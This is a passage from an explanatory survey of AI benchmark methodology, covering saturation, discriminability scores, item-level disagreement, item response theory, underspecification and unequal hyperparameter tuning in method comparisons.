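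Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, for example, still separated the leading models after years of use. This result comes from comparing existing benchmarks, not from an experiment, so other differences between the benchmarks could explain it. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and experts may have written harder questions.

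Several other safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

The researchers also found that keeping test data hidden gave no protection against saturation, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude that secrecy doesn't help. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from about one in two to one in four, there would be a 26% chance that two or more of the four private benchmarks were saturated, and the study would find no benefit. A better argument for the researchers' advice is that a hidden test stops models from memorising the answers but not from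 becoming good at the task.

### When a saturated test has done its job

Saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and the best models get nearly everything right, they may have mastered the task. The 60-benchmark study makes this point and describes saturation as neutral. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast conversation with two of its benchmark developers, also treats saturation as less alarming than it seems.

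This reply fits MATH-500 fairly well. A user who needs competition-style problems of that difficulty solved can choose among the top five models by price. The five may still differ on harder problems that the test does not include, so their scores don't show that they are equally good at mathematics. The reply fits LiveBench badly, because models that miss a fifth of the questions have not mastered the task unless those questions are faulty.

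A saturated benchmark can still separate weaker systems. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports MATH-500 scores from 49% to 87% for 11 open models of various sizes. A developer of small models could still learn a good deal from this test.

### Spread among all models

Qian and colleagues propose their own measure of discriminative power, the discriminability score. It covers all the tested models and not only the leaders:

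$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{\sigma}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{d}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, *s̄* is their mean, and *d* is the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points. The researchers regard a value above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. MATH-500 gets 0.16, while AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, gets 0.74.

Most of that difference comes from dividing by the mean. The standard deviations are similar, at 11.9 points on MATH-500 and 14.8 on AIME 2024, but the models averaged 71% on the first and only 19% on the second, so the same spread counts for almost four times as much on AIME. Using the share of wrong answers instead leaves the gaps between models unchanged, but it reverses the order of the two tests, with 0.39 for MATH-500 and 0.18 for AIME 2024. A measure of how well a test separates models should not depend on whether one counts right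 or wrong answers in this way.

The 2-point threshold is also too low for a short test. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so any two models that don't tie count as different, even though the standard error of a 20% score on 30 problems is about 7 points. As the previous section described, a test this short easily produces false gains, yet it does very well by this measure. The estimates are also rough. Qian and colleagues' 95% interval for MATH-500 runs from 0.09 to 0.52, which covers ratings from minimal to good.

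In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid dividing by the mean and measure remaining headroom separately. They collected published results for 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their discrimination score combines the distance between the 10th and 90th percentile scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a small threshold. Their headroom score depends mainly on how many points the models still miss, with more weight on stronger models' results.

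The two scores can differ widely. τ²-bench Telecom, a test of telephone-company customer service, got 0.90 for discrimination but only 0.11 for headroom. Its reported scores ranged widely, but many strong models were already close to the top. Such a benchmark separates good models from poor ones but will soon be unable to separate the good ones from each other. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, got 0.66 for discrimination and 0.63 for headroom.

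Here too, the treatment of noise is weak. The threshold for a meaningful difference is 2% of the range of observed scores, so it shrinks as the scores bunch together. HumanEval therefore scored perfectly on this part of the measure, based on only four models. If those models spanned 15 points, the threshold was 0.3 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems is worth.

### Scores that come in large steps

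Some benchmarks cannot separate systems because they allow only a few different scores. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. Teams improved the instructions for planning a task in one track and the program that carried out the plan in the other. Every team had to use the same language model.

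The public leaderboard scored each entry as pass or fail on 11 scenarios, so each scenario was worth 9.09 points. Four teams tied for first place in the planning track at 72.73%, or 8 scenarios out of 11. One had made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter code, while another had written a prompt about twelve times as long. Either the extra work had no effect on performance or 11 scenarios were too few to detect it.

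The organisers then ran the entries on 11 scenarios that the teams had never seen. Patel and colleagues report that the hidden scores of three tied entries were spread over 18 points, but their detailed results list one of those three with a public score of 71.43%, slightly below the tie. Hidden scores are available for three of the entries that did tie at 72.73%. They are 63.64%, 54.55% and 54.55%, a difference of one scenario. Even 18 points would be only two scenarios, and a score of 8 out of 11 has a standard error of 13 points, so the hidden round broke the tie but could not show which entry was better.

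In the execution track, the correlation between 13 teams' public and hidden scores was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that the public ranking did not predict hidden performance. But with so few teams and only five distinct public scores, they could easily have missed a moderate positive relationship.

The final ranking gave scores to three decimal places, which hid how coarse the underlying results were. LostSouls finished third with 51.864 points and BlueCube fourth with 51.863. The formula combined the public and hidden results with a measure of semantic match that was supposed to count for 10%. But the organisers left this measure on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other two ran from 0 to 100, so it could add only a small fraction of a point. Without it, LostSouls and BlueCube would have tied at 51.818. Converting it to the right scale would have swapped first and second place.

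Patel and colleagues recommend more scenarios or partial credit. More scenarios would make the steps between possible scores smaller and reduce chance error. Partial credit makes ties rarer, but it improves the ranking only if a half-finished task indicates a better system than a failed one. With 11 scenarios, the choice of tasks would still add a lot of chance error under any scoring scheme.

### A harder version of the same benchmark

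When top scores bunch together, developers often release a harder version. The software company Cognition did this with FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI system's changes to their code. Graders score each solution against a weighted list of criteria, but a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version's main set has 100 tasks, and each result is an average over five runs.

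Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the results of eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
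| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The scores of the first six models in the table span 7.6 points on version 1.1 and 21.6 points on version 2.0. For all eight models, the span grows from 10.7 to 27.8 points. The best model scored under 55% on version 1.1, which is not near the ceiling, so that version's problem was closer to stagnation than to saturation.

Most of the extra spread among the six models comes from the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the next model below it, which grew from 3.3 points on version 1.1 to 14.2 on version 2.0. The gap between the two leaders grew only from 1.3 to 2.7 points, and the four models behind them are still close together, with a spread of 4.7 points instead of 3.0. The table supports Cognition's claim that the new version separates tiers of capability more clearly, but it is much weaker evidence about the order within a tier. If version 2.0 also has about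 100 tasks, the choice of tasks alone could give each leading score a standard error of up to 5 points.

Cognition also argues that the benchmark is far from saturated because the best model scores only 45%. A low top score leaves room for improvement, but as version 1.1 showed, it doesn't guarantee that the models' scores will spread out.

The cause of the wider spread is uncertain because Cognition changed both the tasks and the grading. The new tasks come from 55% more software projects, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. There are also 43% more blocking criteria, which can widen gaps even if the programming is no harder. Suppose one model meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time and another 90%, independently of the others. With seven criteria per task, they would avoid a zero on 70% and 48% of tasks, a gap of 22 points. With ten criteria, the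 figures would be 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points. That increase is small compared with the one in the table, but real criteria differ in difficulty and failures tend to occur together. Cognition could separate the two causes by grading the old tasks by the new standards.

Cognition also has a stake in the ranking. Its *Research* page says that the company trains its own models for software engineering, and SWE-2 is one of them. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* acknowledges that grading by criteria like these is subjective and describes a manual review of every task to limit the problem. The revision did not favour the company's own model, which fell from third place to sixth.

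## Can systems with the same total score still differ?

Two systems with the same total score can differ on many individual items, because the total shows how many items a system solved but not which ones. Suppose A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 test items. If they fail the same 200, their results match on every item. If they have no failures in common, each solves the 200 items the other fails, so their results differ on 400 items, or 40% of the test.

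If two systems have the same accuracy *p*, and *p* is at least one half, the share of items that one gets right and the other gets wrong can be at most 2(1 − *p*). This maximum is 10% when both score 95% and 2% when both score 99%, so the leaders on a nearly saturated benchmark cannot differ much on that test.

### What the item-by-item results show

The paired test described earlier uses the items that exactly one system gets right, but only to judge whether either system leads. If A and B each get 200 of those items right, the test finds no leader, just as it would if they had agreed on every item. The number of such items therefore has to be checked separately.

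Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini, a small model, got 3,253 items right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a much larger one, got 3,239. The totals differ by 14 items, but on 2,158 items, 37% of the test, one model was right and the other was wrong.

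Some disagreement is to be expected even without any pattern in it. If A's successes were unrelated to B's, two systems at 80% would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items. Error consistency, a measure set out in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), takes this into account:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their successes were unrelated. For A and B, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.68, and κ is 1 if they fail the same items, 0 if their failures are unrelated, and −0.25 if they never fail the same item. Without the correction for expected agreement, the score mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two systems that are each 95% accurate still agree on 90.5% of items when their failures are unrelated.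 The counts for Phi and DeepSeek give a κ of about 0.24, so knowing which items one of them solved helps only modestly in predicting the other's results.

Language models that sample their answers can also get different results each time they run. A model with an 80% chance of solving every item would be right in one run and wrong in another on 32% of items, the same share as for two unrelated systems with that accuracy. Disagreement between two such models means little unless it exceeds the disagreement between repeated runs of each. This problem does not affect the BBH results, because their leaderboard takes the option to which a model assigns the highest probability.

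Grouping the items by task shows where the systems differ. Phi answered 92.0% of the questions about adjective order correctly and DeepSeek 56.0%, while on questions about geometric shapes Phi got 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Each task has 250 items, so the standard error of these gaps is about 4 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of 36 and 34 points, even though these two tasks were picked from 24.

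But different results do not always come from different abilities. Another BBH task, Web of Lies, consists of 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth, each with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 48.8% and 51.2% and disagreed on every item. BgGPT probably always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always "No", since *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that models on this leaderboard never fail to give an answer. A third model, calme, got 229 of the 250 right, so the task can be solved.

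Luo and colleagues estimated the net effect of such tendencies on each model's score. Removing this effect moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The new ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced the ranking's agreement with one based on the wording of the answer options instead of their letters.

### Item response theory

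A total gives every item the same weight, although some items are much better than others at separating systems. Item response theory, a method from the study of human tests, estimates an ability θ for each system together with a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a* for each item. The chance that a system solves an item is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Take two systems with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5, and three invented items:

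| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 1 | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Too easy | −2 | 2 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Poorly discriminating | 1 | 0.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The first item separates the systems by 46 points. The second barely separates them because it is far too easy for both, and a saturated benchmark consists largely of such items. The third has the right difficulty, but a stronger system is barely more likely to answer it correctly, as might happen if the question were ambiguous. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) generalizes the first two cases. An item is most informative about a system when its difficulty is close to the system's ability, and high discrimination helps much less when the two are far apart.

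Two systems with the same total score can receive different ability estimates. If the item properties are known, each estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items the system solved. In that sum, the well-matched item counts ten times as much as the poorly discriminating one.

The properties of items are never known exactly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes that 12 models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty. But *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than the large samples used in human testing. Twelve models may be enough to describe a whole benchmark but too few to decide how much weight to give a single item.

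A single ability per system also cannot describe Phi and DeepSeek. The formula gives the system with the higher ability a better chance on every item, but each of these models leads the other by more than 30 points on some task. Luo and colleagues therefore place every model and item on a two-dimensional map and lower a model's chance of success on an item as the distance between the two grows. When they hid some of the results for 100 models and predicted them, the map improved the predictions in all ten trials, even though the formula already allowed for each model's strengths by task and by correct answer.

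### How many independent signals a benchmark carries

If all the items in a benchmark favour the same systems, two systems with equal totals will tend to have similar results across the items. The total can hide more differences when different items favour different systems. Sha and Zhao (2026) measure this in *BenchScope* with a number they call effective dimensionality.

They start with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. From each row they subtract its average, which removes differences in difficulty. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the table into separate patterns of variation with strengths σ. One pattern might be that some models pass more tasks of every kind, and another that some do better on web tasks and worse on data analysis. A pattern's share of the total variation, λ, is its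 own σ² divided by the sum of σ² over all the patterns. The effective dimensionality is then

$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{1}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\lambda_3^2+\cdots}$$

It is 1 for a single pattern and 5 for five equally strong patterns. Two patterns with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2, because the second contributes little.

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks. Three that show the range are BigCodeBench, which has practical programming tasks; SWE-bench Verified; and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software functions correctly.

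| Benchmark | Tasks and models | ED | ED with 300 tasks and 50 models | Patterns stronger than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 and 153 | 28.9 | 19.7 | about 8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 and 134 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 4 to 6 |
| BFCL | 1,000 and 109 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last column is the most useful because noise also creates patterns. A table of coin tosses the same size as BigCodeBench's would have an effective dimensionality of about 135. When Sha and Zhao repeatedly split the BigCodeBench models into random halves, only the strongest pattern clearly appeared in both halves, and the second strongest appeared only marginally. BigCodeBench probably measures more than SWE-bench Verified, but not four times as much.

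One pattern accounts for 81% of the variation between models across BFCL's 20 task categories, so two models with equal BFCL totals are likely to perform similarly on most of the test. Equal totals on BigCodeBench leave more room for both real differences and noise.

Library labels were a poor guide to variety within BigCodeBench too. A hundred tasks that all used the pandas library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for a hundred tasks drawn from seven libraries.

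The result also depends on the models. With only 10 models, BigCodeBench's figure drops from 29 to 7. The Open LLM Leaderboard reports six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models, but together these scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.7, and the rankings on BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96. The leaderboard includes very weak and very strong models, and overall strength dominates any correlation across such a range. This is consistent with the large differences between Phi and DeepSeek, because models of similar strength can still have different profiles. For example, the model with the highest average across the six benchmarks came 441st in mathematics.

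### Benchmarks that are said to measure the same thing

A second benchmark for the same ability helps break a tie only if both benchmarks rank systems by that ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers say they measure. They dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems and compared the rankings on the other 48.

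The models' rankings were generally similar across reasoning benchmarks, and also across knowledge benchmarks. But rankings on one reasoning benchmark matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels did not correspond to distinct abilities. Rankings were much less consistent across safety benchmarks, with correlations often near zero or negative among those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content.

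How a benchmark was scored predicted its ranking better than its subject did. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, or free answers graded by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a subject. When the researchers distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other formats, format had a coefficient of 0.526 and subject no longer helped predict the correlations.

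BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to measure mainly reasoning. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reads carelessly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Two models with the same BBQ score could therefore read equally carefully and still differ in bias.

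Weak agreement does not show that any benchmark is at fault. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Unreliable rankings would also lower the correlations, and the study's check on this is limited. Its rankings matched those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project at Stanford, fairly well on ten benchmarks, but only three models appeared in both datasets. The strong agreement among capability benchmarks also needs caution. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so differences in overall strength probably account for much of the agreement, which is little help in separating two models of similar strength.

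### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

Systems can agree on nearly every test item and still behave differently on other inputs. In an artificial example from *Rashomon Alignment* (2026), two classifiers are each 94% accurate but agree on only 45% of the space of possible inputs. They can disagree on at most 12% of the test items, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. Most of their disagreement must therefore lie where the test has few items.

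In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that models with equal test scores can still differ in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Test scores don't distinguish these models, so something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

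The team trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation hurt some copies more than others, so they had evidently learned different ways of recognising objects that worked about equally well on clear images. Their ordinary test scores were too similar to indicate which copies would cope best with pixelation.

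Different behaviour does not always change the score. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. But the copies averaged 26% accuracy on ObjectNet, so many of these disagreements were between two wrong answers. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

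In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition. They adapted an existing model to 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, using six seeds. On held-out clean LibriSpeech recordings, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The version with the fewest errors on LibriSpeech had the most on Common Voice.

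Harder recordings explain part of this. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on clean audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The spread was much larger on Common Voice than on the difficult audiobooks, so the change of source seems to matter more than the difficulty. The evidence comes from one family of models, though a version with a decoder four times as large, trained with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's influence on most measures of how unequally the model served groups of speakers.

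Retraining the system and scoring every copy on the same benchmark would not reveal this problem. The seed variance from the earlier formula would look negligible, although it could be large when people use the system.

### When the leading systems fail together

Close totals can also reflect real similarity. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios, such as planning the synthesis of a molecule. They compared the best model from each of four developers: GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios was above 0.8, so the models tended to score low on the same scenarios. On 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, all four models failed the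 same four questions. If their failures had been unrelated, all four would have failed only 1.4 questions in common on average, even if each model had failed half of the 22.

Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data cause the shared failures. Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence for this than failing the same questions, because some questions are harder than others for any system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed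 a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, but so would mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong, and the agreement will rise with accuracy.

The similarity also has limits. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive model that was not among the four, solved nine questions that every other model failed, all among the hardest in Song and colleagues' set. No model led on all eight of the longer research projects, which required models to propose hypotheses and revise them after simulations.

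Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for complementary strengths in a larger group of 15 models. On a sample of MMLU-Pro questions, the best model got 85% right, while 97% were answered correctly by at least one model. This gap may reflect lucky guesses rather than differences in knowledge, because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If the other 14 models guessed at random on such a question, at least one would be right 77% of the time. Questions without options are a better test. On MATH-500, all 67 models in a wider comparison failed the same 5.2% of problems. When Chen removed the answer options from the GPQA-Diamond science questions, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7%.

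Chen also tried to exploit the differences with routers, programs that choose a model for each question. On a mix of older benchmarks, the best single model scored 92%, and a perfect router would have scored 97%. The best of four routers achieved about 9% of that possible gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. Either many of the differences between models on single questions are due to chance, or a question's wording is not enough to predict which model will get it right.

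## Do reported gains survive when every method is tuned with equal care?

Many reported gains shrink or disappear when researchers tune the older method as carefully as the new one, though some survive. Tuning alone can produce a lead, because developers try several hyperparameter settings and report the best result. The more settings they try, the higher that result tends to be.

### The best of many trials

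In one trial, a developer picks a setting at random, trains a model with it and scores the model on the validation data. Let *F*(*v*) be the chance that a single trial scores *v* or less. The best of *n* independent trials is *v* or less only if all *n* of them are, so the chance of that is *F*(*v*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this to calculate the expected best score:

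$$E[\text{best of }n]=\sum_v v\,\big(F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big)$$

Here *F*(*v*<sup>−</sup>) is the chance that a single trial scores below *v*, so the bracketed term is the chance that the best score is exactly *v*.

Suppose A and B are the same method under two names. Across settings, their scores average 80% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. A's developers try one setting and can expect a score of 80%, while B's developers try 20 and can expect their best score to be about 81.9%.

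| Trials | Expected best score, in points above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

B will score higher 95% of the time, because each of the 21 trials is equally likely to be the best and 20 of them are B's. A method gains most from its first few trials. If A's developers ran ten trials, B's average lead would fall from 1.87 points to 0.33. If scores varied by 5 points between settings instead of 1, every figure in the table would be five times larger, so tuning the baseline too little distorts the comparison most when the method is sensitive to its settings.

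Developers can estimate this curve from a search they have already run. Suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 80. Dodge and colleagues' formula treats these as the only possible scores and estimates that the better of two trials will average 76.0. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that such estimates are too low on average, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the better score over the six pairs of different trials gives 76.7. In one of their simulations, with 25 recorded trials, the error put two text classifiers in the wrong order.

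Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one with more. After 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network. A paper that reported only these final scores would not show that logistic regression is the better choice for someone with little time.

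The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much tuning went into a published result. Dodge and colleagues searched at random for good settings of BiDAF, a question-answering model, and needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected best score matched the published one. Among the models in another paper, on whether one sentence follows from another, the newly proposed model needed about 20 trials to match its published score, and the simplest baseline needed 2. This is consistent with the new model having been tuned more but doesn't prove it, because an experienced developer may find good settings by hand in far fewer trials than a random search.

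### Better settings and lucky runs

The best of 20 trials may have better settings than the rest, or it may have been lucky with its seed or with the validation items. If both influences follow bell curves, the part of the lead that remains on average after retraining and testing on new items is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{settings}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{settings}}^2+\sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation that one influence produces. In the example, suppose that settings contribute 0.8 points and luck 0.6, which together give the standard deviation of 1. The share is then 64%. Of B's 1.87-point lead, about 1.2 points come from better settings, and the other 0.7 would disappear. If the settings made no difference at all, the whole lead would disappear.

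The 1.2 points benefit anyone who uses B's settings, but they do not make B a better method, since A's developers could have found the same settings. Testing the chosen model on new items removes only the luck with the validation items. Researchers have to train again to remove the luck of the seed as well.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared two optimizers, the rules that decide how to change a model's internal numbers at each training step. They tried 23 settings per optimizer and task with one seed, retrained the best setting with five other seeds, and used the test data only after fixing every choice. Luck in the search could still have led them to a poor setting, but these precautions kept it from inflating the final scores.

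### Equal in what sense?

Giving every method the same settings favours whichever method those settings suit. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, and a rival called Lion both use weight decay, which shrinks the model's internal numbers slightly at every step. Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026) that AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and Lion with about 0.6. A comparison that fixes weight decay at 0.1 for both therefore handicaps Lion.

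Giving each method the same number of trials avoids this problem but favours methods that are easy to tune. Suppose 20% of the settings in A's search range work well, but only 5% of those in B's do. Ten random trials will include a good setting 89% of the time for A but only 40% for B. B would need about 45 trials to have the same chance as A.

Akhtar and colleagues measured how much the results of AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer, depend on the number of settings tried. They repeatedly drew one or more of their 23 settings at random and compared the best of the draw with the best of all 23. When they drew one setting, the average error during training was 13.7% higher than the best for Muon and 7.5% higher for AdamW. When they drew ten, it was 0.7% higher for Muon and 0.1% higher for AdamW. They add that these numbers depend on which settings were among the 23.

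Trials also differ in how long they take. In Dodge and colleagues' sentiment task, one trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, so ten neural network trials took as long as about 250 logistic regression trials. Giving each method equal time would be fairer for a user with a deadline, but it would favor the method with more efficient code.

The hardest condition to meet is a search range that suits each method equally well. If two methods share one range of learning rates, the range may contain the best value for one and miss it for the other. When the best setting found lies at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, so researchers should extend the search. Akhtar and colleagues did so until the best learning rates for AdamW and Muon lay inside the range. A third optimizer, a modified Muon, still did best at the edge on all four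 tasks, so they interpret its results cautiously.

Even then, the older method may have an advantage that nobody can measure, because years of use have taught researchers where to look for AdamW's best settings. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can correct for this experience. They recommend that papers at least report the number of trials and the ranges searched. Of 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges.

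### Image generators and unfamiliar data

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train an image generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a well-known early study of unequal tuning, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) searched widely for good settings for several versions of the method. Most versions reached similar scores given enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the original. The researchers concluded that a larger tuning budget could explain many reported improvements.

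*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods meant to help models handle unfamiliar kinds of data, such as recognising objects in sketches after learning from photographs and paintings. The baseline was plain training on all the available data. When every method had the same conditions, none beat this baseline by more than a point on average across the datasets.

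That study also exposed a problem with the rules for tuning. Researchers who choose settings by checking performance on sketches have used data the model is not supposed to have seen. If they check on photographs and paintings instead, they may choose settings that work badly on sketches. The same method can do well under one rule and poorly under the other, so researchers have to report which data they used to choose settings. The one-point limit applies only to averages, so a method could still help more on a particular dataset.

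Researchers have since re-examined many other areas, including recommender systems, neural network pruning, model merging and variants of preference training. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) list these in *Learning Rate Matters* and also re-examine a popular method for fine-tuning language models (training an existing model further for a particular task).

### Why LoRA's variants ended up level

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's internal numbers, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original numbers alone and trains a small correction. If *W* is one of the model's matrices (tables of numbers) and *x* its input, LoRA replaces the output *Wx* with

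$$Wx+\gamma BAx$$

where *A* and *B* are two much smaller matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *A* has 8 rows and *B* has 8 columns, so together they hold only 65,536.

Dozens of papers have proposed improvements to LoRA. PiSSA, for example, starts *A* and *B* from the strongest components of *W*, whereas LoRA starts *A* from random numbers and *B* from zeros. The PiSSA paper reported a gain of about 10% on a mathematics benchmark, and the paper on DoRA, another variant, reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

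Lee and colleagues checked how 64 such papers had tuned their methods. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one varied the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the model processes per step) and the rank. They then retuned LoRA and nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. On mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. When they tested LoRA and four variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the spreads were between 0.43 and 1.81 points.

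Their results for another small model, Gemma-3-1B, show how a fixed learning rate can produce almost any conclusion. These are mathematics scores with a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

PiSSA leads by 4.6 points at the lowest of these rates and trails by 4.3 at 0.0011. The two best scores differ by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

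The likely reason is that PiSSA starts from a steeper place. Close to the best solution, the training error in one direction behaves like ½λ*x*², where *x* is the distance still to go and λ is the curvature, or how sharply the error rises. A training step with learning rate η changes *x* to

$$x-\eta\lambda x=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

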